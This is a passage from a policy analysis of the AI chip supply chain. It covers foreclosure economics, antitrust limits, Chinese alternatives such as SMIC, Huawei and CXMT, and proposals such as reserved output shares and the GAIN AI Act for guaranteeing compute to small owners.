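An American government that took over TSMC's fabs in Arizona might keep the cooperation of foreign suppliers, at least at first. But Stratechery notes that chips made there have had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so the government would get only unfinished dies from the fabs. Data centres are better targets because their accelerators already work, and a government could run them with electricity, spare parts and a much smaller staff than a fab needs.

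Force can stop chip production more easily than it can direct it. Stratechery warns that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. Stratechery therefore argues for keeping China dependent on TSMC. An attempt to outbuild every rival could provoke an attack on the factories it relies on.

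### When refusing to supply pays

Companies usually want to sell, which also limits how they use their power. Economists call it foreclosure when a company that controls an essential input denies it to rivals in another market. For example, a chipmaker with its own data centres might refuse to sell chips to competing cloud companies.

Economists associated with the University of Chicago replied that a monopolist can often collect its full profit without excluding anyone. Suppose users will pay $40,000 for the work an accelerator does over its life. The chipmaker would spend $10,000 to run it, so it would earn $30,000 by keeping the chip. A more efficient cloud company would spend only $8,000, so it would pay up to $32,000 for the chip. The chipmaker can therefore earn up to $2,000 more by selling to its rival. Google's supply of TPUs to Anthropic, which competes directly with it in AI models,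 fits this reasoning.

The economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole showed how exclusion can still be profitable when a supplier can't promise to limit its sales. Suppose that chips cost nothing to make or run, that each provides one unit of computing, and that users rent 100 − P units at a price of P. If a chipmaker were the only company renting to users, it would rent out 50 units at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. It could earn the same by selling 25 chips to each of two cloud companies and charging each company 1,250 in total.

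But once the first company has its 25 chips, the second would pay about 1,406 for 37.5. The extra chips would push the rental price down to 37.5, so the first company's chips would bring in only 938. It foresees this and refuses to pay 1,250 at the start. If the companies can't see each other's contracts, the chipmaker ends up selling 33.3 chips to each and earning 2,222. With n competing cloud companies, it earns

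profit = 10,000n / (n + 1)².

That gives a profit of 826 with ten buyers and 98 with a hundred. An exclusive deal with a single buyer would restore the profit to 2,500, so the supplier has more reason to exclude others as buyers become more numerous and compete harder. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that many small cloud companies or cooperatives will rent out compute.

A shortage removes this particular motive. If the factory can make only 40 chips, users pay 60 for each, and the chipmaker can earn 2,400 however many buyers it has, because nobody fears that it will flood the market. The problem would return if capacity became plentiful.

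A supplier can also profit from refusing to sell when it can't charge as much as buyers would pay. If a law or the chipmaker's own pricing policy held the price in the earlier example to $25,000, keeping the chip would earn $5,000 more than selling it. A supplier may also refuse a customer that could use the input to become its rival. Both conditions could apply to cloud companies. Marciniak (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that one company can reserve scarce processors, sell computing to AI developers, invest in those developers and compete with them.

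The profit calculation leaves out the pursuit of political power. In the first example, refusing the rival costs the chipmaker $2,000 a chip. A ruler who wanted the rival excluded could make refusal profitable by offering the chipmaker $2,001 a chip. In a shortage, the ruler might not have to offer anything, because an approved buyer would pay the same price.

### Why TSMC and Nvidia want many customers

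TSMC has promised since its founding in 1987 not to compete with its customers by selling its own chips. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google show TSMC their most valuable designs years before release, and would be less willing to do so if TSMC sold rival products. Apple used to buy its phone processors from Samsung, a rival phone maker, but began moving production to TSMC in 2014 after years of lawsuits with Samsung.

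TSMC could take more of Nvidia's profit by raising its prices, without designing an accelerator of its own. By Epoch AI's estimates, doubling what TSMC charges for the dies and packaging in a B200 would add about $1,970 to the chip's cost and, if Nvidia kept its price, reduce Nvidia's profit on the chip by less than 8%. TSMC's restraint suggests that it values long relationships and does not want to drive customers to Samsung or Intel. Its promise not to compete with its customers makes it less likely that TSMC will keep accelerators for itself and outbuild everyone else, but does not protect people who buy from those customers.

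Nvidia has a reason to help some smaller buyers. As the hyperscalers improve their own accelerators, they can bargain harder when buying Nvidia's, while CoreWeave and other smaller cloud companies have no accelerators of their own. In September 2025 Nvidia, which owns shares in CoreWeave, agreed to buy through April 2032 any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a guarantee makes it easier for a cloud company to borrow money and build.

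This gives Nvidia a commercial interest in preventing the hyperscalers from owning everything, even if, as Huang says, it does not favour smaller clouds when it allocates chips. But a cloud company is not very independent if it relies on Nvidia for chips and some of its capital, and as a buyer of last resort. Nvidia's interest in spreading ownership also does not extend to households. It needs enough customers to offset the hyperscalers, and a few dozen large cloud companies would do that with far less trouble than a hundred thousand small owners.

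### What antitrust law can reach

Antitrust law can stop some companies from gaining the power to exclude others. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm, which licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. The FTC argued that Nvidia could use Arm to undermine those rivals, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. Antitrust law can also punish suppliers that collude, including foreign ones. In 2005 Samsung agreed to pay a $300 million fine in the United States for fixing DRAM prices, and Hynix, now SK Hynix, agreed to pay $185 million.

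Forcing a company to sell is much harder. American courts generally let even a monopolist choose its customers, with a narrow exception for some monopolists that end a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. European law can require a dominant company to supply an input if a competitor cannot do without it, the refusal would eliminate competition, and the company has no objective justification. A household that wants an accelerator for its own use does not compete with Nvidia, and a real shortage could justify turning some buyers away. Marciniak notes that European authorities have identified access to compute as a possible means of shutting out competitors, so a small cloud company might have a better case.

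Courts cannot create a second maker of EUV machines. Akimitsu argues that merger reviews can shape cloud and AI model companies but cannot reach the most concentrated steps, which are controlled by foreign companies or governments. This is slightly overstated, since foreign makers of DRAM memory were fined. But Akimitsu is right about government action, because antitrust authorities can't overrule China's mineral policy or an American export ban.

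Nvidia has faced conflicting requirements under Chinese antitrust law and American export controls. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later forbade many of those sales, and in September 2025 China's regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law. A duty to supply does little to help customers if the supplier's own government prohibits the sale. The Defense Production Act can also give American companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement.

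### Governments at the centre of a network

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states exploit central positions in economic networks, a practice they called weaponized interdependence. A state with legal authority over a central company can use it to cut others off from the network (the chokepoint effect) or to gather information (the panopticon effect). States have used SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, in both ways. The United States examined SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

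TSMC inspects data centres and reviews its customers' customers, and Nvidia's forecasts cover most large buyers. A government that obtained these companies' records could find the owners of chips as well as cut off their supply. It would learn less about gaming cards that households bought from shops.

When suppliers or governments restrict sales, they give buyers a reason to find alternatives. In 2019, Japan tightened export rules on three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. South Korean manufacturers replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride, and by 2020 their imports of it from Japan had fallen by more than four-fifths, but they still bought most of their advanced photoresist there. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales to China will push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).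 ASML has an interest in making this argument, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. The argument is also weaker for a cooperative than for a country with a chip industry, because a cooperative that is refused chips cannot build its own fab.

### If one government could coerce several suppliers

Mutual dependence protects people less if one government can coerce several suppliers at once. Akimitsu cites a model by Christopher Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant state gains concessions by coordinating threats across many economic relationships. The United States could threaten to withhold components from ASML, machines from TSMC and licences from SK Hynix. Any of the three could retaliate by halting the supply of accelerators, but it alone would be punished, while everybody who feared American dominance would benefit. Each might therefore comply and hope that another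 refused.

The MATCH Act would put part of this approach into law. If allies missed its deadline for matching American restrictions, the Commerce Department would have to apply those restrictions to the allies' equipment. TrendForce reports that the department could do so through critical components under US jurisdiction. ASML could lose as much as $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected.

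Objections like these have had some effect. Opposition from equipment makers helped get a China-wide ban on one type of etching machine dropped from the bill. But allies have tended to bargain over the details and then go along with much of what Washington wanted, as the earlier Dutch limits on ASML's sales to China suggest.

Foreign governments bargain with the United States because their companies lose money when they lose sales to China. Few foreign suppliers would lose anything if the United States kept accelerators from its own small owners, since other buyers would take the chips. The US government also wouldn't need to coerce these suppliers, because it already has legal authority over Nvidia and the other American chip designers. Mutual dependence therefore gives small American owners almost no protection against being denied chips.

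Control of chip manufacturing offers more protection against outbuilding, because a ruler would still need Taiwanese, South Korean and Dutch suppliers to keep delivering. They would have good reason to stop if they thought the ruler meant to dominate their countries too, but for a while the orders would look like ordinary business. Suppose the ruler took over the five American hyperscalers, which hold 71% of the world's compute, and got 90% of new chips. If the world's stock of compute grew 2.7-fold a year, the ruler would hold about 87% of it after two years. Stopping deliveries then would keep that share from rising, but the ruler would still have the chips already delivered.

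## Rival factories and substitutes for the scarce parts

A supplier's hold on a step in chipmaking weakens when another company learns to do the same work, or when buyers find a way to do without the part. Governments and companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea and China are spending heavily on both. But some of their factories have only been announced, and others will make chips only for their owners, so new factories could open without giving small buyers any new sellers.

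### Other makers of leading-edge logic

Samsung and Intel are gaining customers largely because TSMC has run short of wafers, though Chiam and colleagues consider TSMC's technology clearly better. Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. Samsung's contract with Tesla, announced in July 2025, is worth $16.5 billion and runs to the end of 2033. That is about $2 billion a year, an amount TSMC earned every four days in the third quarter of 2026.

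Intel began making processors on its 18A process in Arizona in 2025, mostly for its own products. It warned that year that it might stop developing the next process, 14A, if no large outside customer committed to it. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expect companies that give Intel work to earn goodwill in Washington. If Intel won more customers, chip designers would depend less on TSMC and more on the US government.

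Japan is trying to create a leading-edge foundry almost from nothing. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, backed Rapidus in 2022, and by 2025 the government had promised it more than 1.7 trillion yen. Rapidus licensed technology from IBM, made its first working 2nm transistors at a pilot plant in Hokkaido in July 2025, and set 2027 as its target for mass production. It wants to make small batches quickly for many designers, which would suit a cooperative that commissioned its own chip. It has not yet shown that it can make wafers in volume at a good yield.

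TSMC's fabs abroad give more governments some power over the company, but TSMC still controls the fabs' output. Its first Arizona fab has made 4nm chips since late 2024. TSMC equipped its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, for 12nm and older processes and planned much the same for Dresden, Germany, so neither can make current accelerators.

### Terafab

The most ambitious new entrant of 2026 is Terafab, a joint project of Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, the first phase, in Grimes County, Texas, will cost $16.8 billion and use Intel's 14A process. The finished campus would make logic and memory chips and also package and test them on one site. The first-phase budget is about three-quarters of what TSMC is spending on each of its Arizona fabs.

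The project still depends on many established suppliers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that Intel will license the process while Musk's team builds and runs the plant, and that the team has begun ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Terafab's managers have also talked to TSMC, which will not license its technology but might help build and maintain the plant in return for renting some of the capacity.

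Musk told investors in October that volume production at Terafab should begin by the third quarter of 2028, but put "big error bars" on the date, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). By the estimates of TSMC's chief executive, a plant begun in August 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. Terafab eventually aims to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States, but has given no date for reaching that goal.

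Citing The Information, Prior (2026) reports in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla (NASDAQ* that an ASML machine due at the Austin test site by the end of 2026 will arrive in early 2027, because the line is not ready for it. Musk still wants a test chip working there by May or June. As a fallback, Tesla has discussed having Intel's own foundry make its chips. The whole project could cost more than $100 billion, and the two companies have not agreed on who will pay for what.

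Terafab's chips would go only into Tesla's robots and cars and SpaceX's planned data centres in space. If the project succeeds, Musk will no longer depend on TSMC to expand, but a cooperative will have no new supplier to buy from. It might still benefit if Musk's companies ordered fewer wafers from TSMC and Samsung, unless larger buyers bought the freed capacity first.

### Packaging and memory

Packaging is the easiest chokepoint to widen. Intel's EMIB method connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, so it does not need a full silicon interposer as CoWoS does. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB to different degrees for their Trainium chips and TPUs. ASE and Amkor can also do CoWoS work. When American export licences for the H200 looked likely, Nvidia went to Amkor to package the chips meant for China.

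Amkor broke ground in October 2025 on a $7 billion packaging campus in Arizona and planned to start production there in early 2028. The campus could end the practice of sending dies made in Arizona back to Taiwan. But ASE and Amkor often work as TSMC's partners, so their new lines do not always give a designer an independent alternative. Designers also still need HBM, whichever company packages their chips.

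Most of the new memory factories belong to the three companies that already make HBM. In December 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new fab in Idaho in mid-2027, a second Idaho fab by the end of 2028 and no supply from New York until 2030. SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in Indiana in the second half of 2028, and Samsung planned to open its next plant in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, the same year. These plants will make memory less scarce unless demand grows faster than supply, but buyers with long-term agreements have first claim on much of the output.

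CXMT could become a fourth supplier of HBM. Epoch AI, drawing on estimates by SemiAnalysis, expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It takes about five months to get from starting the wafers to finished accelerators, so most of the 2026 increase won't reach finished chips until 2027. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, and that other Chinese designers get the rest.

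CXMT may help small owners sooner through ordinary memory. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation DRAM platform and two new memory chips of a type used in phones and laptops. Device makers that can buy from CXMT are less exposed when the other three companies switch wafers to HBM.

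### Chinese factories without EUV machines

China has money, engineers and a huge home market, so it is the best test of how well a buyer can replace suppliers that refuse to serve it. Its largest foundry, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by splitting a layer's pattern across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of defects.

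SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that density was still improving but a significant gap in energy efficiency remained. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5nm-class process this decade.

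SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei could get millions of dies a month for its Ascend accelerators from at most 20,000 of those wafers. Yet *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design. Both accounts can be right if Huawei is among the customers SMIC prioritizes. Smaller Chinese designers would then struggle to get capacity at SMIC, as small buyers do elsewhere.

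SMIC is also still much smaller than TSMC. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). That was about a fifteenth of TSMC's revenue, and it covers all of SMIC's chips, most of which are made on older processes.

Yield has improved, though Huawei does not publish it. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of its latest AI dies worked, up from 20% a year earlier. If defects fall at random, with an average of D on each square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that have none is

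Y = e^(−DA).

Each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C measures about 6.65 square centimetres, so a 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. The dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, measure about 4 square centimetres, and 58% of them would work at the same defect rate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. The change leaves each chip with less silicon for arithmetic.

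### The memory in Huawei's chips

HBM limits Huawei's output more than logic chips do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of how many accelerators Huawei will make that year, by memory source.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory |
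|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

That makes 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and about a third of them need foreign memory. The total exceeds Huawei's reported plans from a year earlier. ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI's estimates for smuggled memory are especially uncertain, but the Wall Street Journal has also reported a target of 1.5 million chips.

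Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei, and they are much faster. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute. With Chinese HBM alone, it would make far less. Epoch AI divides that gap into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM.

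For 2026 this is 73 × 2.7, or about 200. By 2028 CXMT's expansion should reduce the first gap to 11, but Nvidia's newer chips will widen the second to about 9, so Nvidia would still make about 100 times as much compute. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of all the AI compute that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China may therefore become a large supplier without catching up with Nvidia.

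Other Chinese designers compete for the same parts. Cambricon set a target of 500,000 AI chips for 2026, but *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) warns that foundry capacity, yields and HBM could all limit its output. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

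### China's EUV prototype

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the main limit on SMIC's processes. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year, partly with components from old ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had particular trouble getting optics as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML.

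*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that there were still no chips by August 2026. It puts China's production of lithography machines at five a year, all DUV, against ASML's 130. A Shanghai company delivered the five that summer for testing in fabs, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). China therefore still relies on imported machines for the older kind of lithography too.

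*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that in October a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that was three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of more than 250 watts. Each exposure needs a certain dose of light, so it would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts as at 250. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade.

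The Tom's Hardware article *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* cites an analyst's comparison that would put China about 15 years from commercial production at ASML's pace. China could move faster because its engineers know the method works and can take apart ASML's old components. Even if a test machine produced chips in 2028 or 2030, that would not mean Chinese fabs could run such machines around the clock.

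Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic in case EUV machines come late. This method, which it calls LogicFolding, fits more transistors into the same area. Huawei says that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, gained 54% in density and used 41% less power. The first folded Ascend is due only in 2030. The method is much harder with large dies, because both layers have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of small phone dies work, about half of the stacked pairs will. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

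### Older processes and other kinds of memory

Buyers who can't get leading-edge chips can use a larger number of older or weaker ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system performed about 1.7 times as many operations a second as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips but drew nearly four times as much power. By that estimate, Huawei needed about three 7nm chips and 2.3 times the electricity to do the work of one 4nm Nvidia chip.

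Some designs avoid HBM altogether. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. If the memory delivers B gigabytes a second and the active weights take up W gigabytes, a single user gets at most

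B / W tokens a second.

Huawei built the Ascend 950PR for the first stage. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. Running a model with 100 gigabytes of active weights, it could generate at most 16 tokens a second for one user, compared with 80 for Nvidia's B300. Serving many users at once produces more tokens each time the chip reads the weights, but a household usually has only one user at a time.

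The American company Groq went further and kept the weights in fast memory on the computing die, so its first chip needed no HBM or CoWoS packaging. GlobalFoundries made the chip on a 14nm process, which doesn't require EUV machines. But each chip held only 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each needs more than 300 of them, which suits a company with many users better than a household. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, which gave the leading supplier some control over even a design that needed none of the scarce parts.

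Small models need no accelerator. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second can run it at up to 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read. But such a model is much less capable than the best ones in data centres, and buyers of new laptops still depend on the memory makers.

### How many old chips match a new one

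A small owner can avoid the queues at TSMC and Nvidia by buying a second-hand accelerator. The table compares Nvidia's B200 with two earlier models, the A100 from 2020 and the H100 from 2022. It uses Nvidia's figures for rated speed and maximum power, which is 400 watts for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 1,000 for the B200.

| Chip | Number that match a B200's 8-bit speed | Their power | Number that match its memory speed | Their power |
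|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7.2 | 2.9 kW | 3.9 | 1.6 kW |
| H100 | 2.3 | 1.6 kW | 2.4 | 1.7 kW |
| B200 | 1 | 1.0 kW | 1 | 1.0 kW |

A100s use nearly three times as much power as a B200 for the same arithmetic. If they ran all year, the extra 1.9 kilowatts needed to match one B200 would come to about 16,500 kilowatt-hours, or $2,500 at 15 cents each, before cooling. That is small compared with the $32,000 price of a B200, so cheap old chips can make sense for an owner with spare electricity. The extra power and equipment are harder to manage at scale. To match 100,000 B200s, a group would need about 720,000 A100s, 290 megawatts instead of 100, and many more cables and switches.

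The supply of old chips is limited too. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2024. If small owners bought all those chips, they would have only about 5% of the compute the world could have by the end of 2026. Rising rental prices also give current owners little reason to sell.

### AI-assisted engineering

AI systems that do engineering work could shorten many of these timetables, but nobody has a good measure of whether they will help challengers more than leaders. A challenger short of experienced engineers may gain most. The Shenzhen team relied heavily on former ASML employees, and a capable AI might replace some of their knowledge. But TSMC has records from millions of wafers that it could use to train an AI to find defects, and no newcomer has similar records.

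Suppose a challenger is two generations behind and each generation takes two years. It needs four years to reach the leader's present level. If AI doubles the pace of both, the challenger needs only two years, but it will still be two generations behind by then. Some steps will also be hard to speed up, since a fab still needs a building and the mirrors in an EUV machine take months to make.

### How many suppliers would be enough

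The table shows what the main challengers could offer a small owner, and which governments could most easily stop them from selling.

| Supplier | Position in late 2026 | Likely buyers | Governments with the most power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's foundry | In production | Designers with large orders | South Korea, United States |
| Intel's foundry | In production, mostly for Intel | Intel and designers with large orders | United States |
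| Rapidus | Mass production planned for 2027 | Designers, including smaller ones | Japan, United States |
| Terafab | Volume production planned for 2028 | Musk's companies | United States |
| CXMT | Making DRAM and expanding HBM | Chinese chip and device makers | China |
| Huawei | In production | Mainly Chinese companies | China |

Only Huawei sells finished accelerators. The others that serve outside customers supply parts and services to chip designers, so they help a household or cooperative only if a designer uses them to make more chips and sells some to small buyers. If a large state or cloud company owned a fab for its own use, that would make the owner more secure without helping anyone else.

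The value of another supplier depends on whether it would refuse for the same reasons as the first. Suppose that a chip has to pass through m steps, with n suppliers at each, and that any one supplier has a chance p of refusing a particular buyer for its own reasons. Suppose also that there is a chance q that a government with power over all of them orders them to refuse. The buyer can then get chips with probability

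(1 − q)(1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

With four steps (design, logic, memory and packaging) and p at 20%, the buyer's chance if no government interferes is 41% with one supplier at each step, 85% with two and 97% with three. If q is also 20%, the chances fall to 33%, 68% and 77%, and adding more suppliers cannot raise them above 80%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The second supplier at each step helps most, and after the third, a buyer gains more from a supplier outside that government's reach than from another within it.

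The independent suppliers also need chips to spare. Small owners who want to keep a tenth of the world's compute need a tenth of the new chips. Huawei's entire 2026 output would have given them less than 3% of the compute added that year. To avoid most of the harm from refusals to sell, small owners would probably need two or three sellers of finished accelerators, each at least partly outside the control of the others' governments. Together, the sellers would need to have about a tenth of world output not already promised to larger buyers. Each would also need its own sources of logic, memory and packaging. Every leading-edge fab outside China uses ASML's machines, so complete independence would also require a second maker of EUV machines, which is unlikely before the 2030s.

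China is the most likely source of a separate supply chain, but not everyone could use it. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, which would deter a cooperative in Ohio even if Huawei had chips to sell. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia might be freer to bargain with suppliers from both countries. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices the Huawei chip offers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar, so it could be a reasonable choice for running models once Huawei makes more chips than its Chinese customers want.

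## Ways to guarantee supply to small owners

More suppliers would give small owners more places to try to buy chips, but no supplier would have to sell to them. A guarantee would oblige somebody to keep supplying them even in a shortage, and preferably even if a government objected. The table compares six possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who would have to agree | How it could be enforced | What it would prevent |
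|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of output | Chipmakers, or a government that can bind them | Audits of shipments, fines, loss of subsidies | Starving, and outbuilding beyond a set point |
| Pooled orders with prepayment | The members and a supplier | Contract law | Starving by the market, but not by a government |
| Duty to supply on equal terms | A legislature | A regulator that hears complaints and inspects contracts | Deliberate refusals to sell |
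| Public stake in a fab | A government and the fab's owners | Shareholder votes and any supply contract | Nothing, unless the stake carries a claim on output |
| Stockpile of chips and spares | Whoever pays for it | Physical possession | Starving, for a few years |
| Ban on remote disabling | A legislature | Firmware inspections and damages | Throttling |

### A share of output or a grant of chips

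Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the total doubles every year, and small owners have none. A government could give them 2 million once, or it could let them buy 10% of all new chips each year.

| Time | World total, in millions | Small owners' share after a one-time grant | Small owners' share if they get 10% of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 10% | 0% |
| After 1 year | 40 | 5% | 5% |
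| After 2 years | 80 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| After 3 years | 160 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| After 5 years | 640 | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The one-time grant would have to be 14 million H100-equivalents, or 70% of all that existed at the start, to match the reserved share after three years. To match it after five years, the grant would have to be 62 million, or three times as many as existed at the start. The reserved share takes longer to overtake the grant when growth is slow. It would take just over two and a half years if the total grew by only 30% a year.

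A later government could repeal the reserved share, but owners would keep the chips they had already bought. Paying for the chips is a harder problem. A tenth of the 33 million H100-equivalents that the world might add in 2026 would cost about $46 billion at the B200's estimated price. That is $46,000 each for a million households, and roughly 1,500 times what Congress approved that year for the National AI Research Resource.

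Small owners might also resell their chips to a hyperscaler at a profit. Congress faced a similar problem in 1971, when it settled Alaska Native land claims partly by giving Native people shares in new corporations. It barred them from selling the shares for 20 years, and later extended the bar until each corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Such a rule for chips would keep ownership dispersed, but an owner who needed money could not sell theirs.

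The Bonneville Project Act of 1937 is a close precedent for reserving output. It gave public bodies and cooperatives first call on power from a new federal dam on the Columbia River. For the first few years it reserved at least half the power for them, though other buyers could use any of that share not yet needed. The dam's administrator also had to give a cooperative reasonable time to raise money before turning it away. A similar rule would help a chip cooperative that cannot borrow until it has a delivery date. However, the US government could set these terms as the dam's owner, and no government owns a leading-edge fab.

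Under a framework the World Health Organization adopted in 2011, vaccine makers that need samples of pandemic flu viruses get them by signing contracts that promise the WHO a share of the vaccine they make during a pandemic, typically around a tenth. Small chip owners have nothing comparable to offer chip makers, but governments have subsidies and export licences. In 2024 the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs, and it could make a future subsidy conditional on reserving a share of output for small owners.

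The reservation would have to cover finished accelerators, not just TSMC's wafers. It would also have to cover chips that companies make for themselves. Otherwise Google could keep all its TPUs, and other companies would have a reason to design their own chips too.

### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act came closest to giving small buyers a legal claim on new AI chips, but Congress dropped it from its 2025 defence bill. The Senate had passed its version of the bill, with the act included, by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act's sponsors wanted to help "small businesses, start-ups, and universities" get the latest GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reports.

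One version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have applied when a company sought a licence to sell data-centre chips to China or another "country of concern". The seller would first have had to advertise the chips publicly and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them. Those who asked would then have had 15 more business days to take material steps towards completing the purchase. The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, expected the export to cause none in the next 12 months, and was not offering foreigners better terms.

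Under the bill, small buyers could have asked for part of a consignment and would have been entitled to terms as good as the foreign customer's. But the bill barred officials from choosing among American buyers. If Microsoft had asked for all of a 100,000-chip consignment and a cooperative had asked for 1,000 chips, Nvidia could have sold everything to Microsoft. Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

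The right would also have depended on the seller wanting to export. If Nvidia had stopped applying to sell to China, the bill would have given Americans no claim on its chips. The bill exempted chips that a company designed and made only for its own use.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act pointed to long waits for chips in the United States. In late 2024, buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the act's certification requirement would damage the global market for American chips and could weaken the country's lead in AI.

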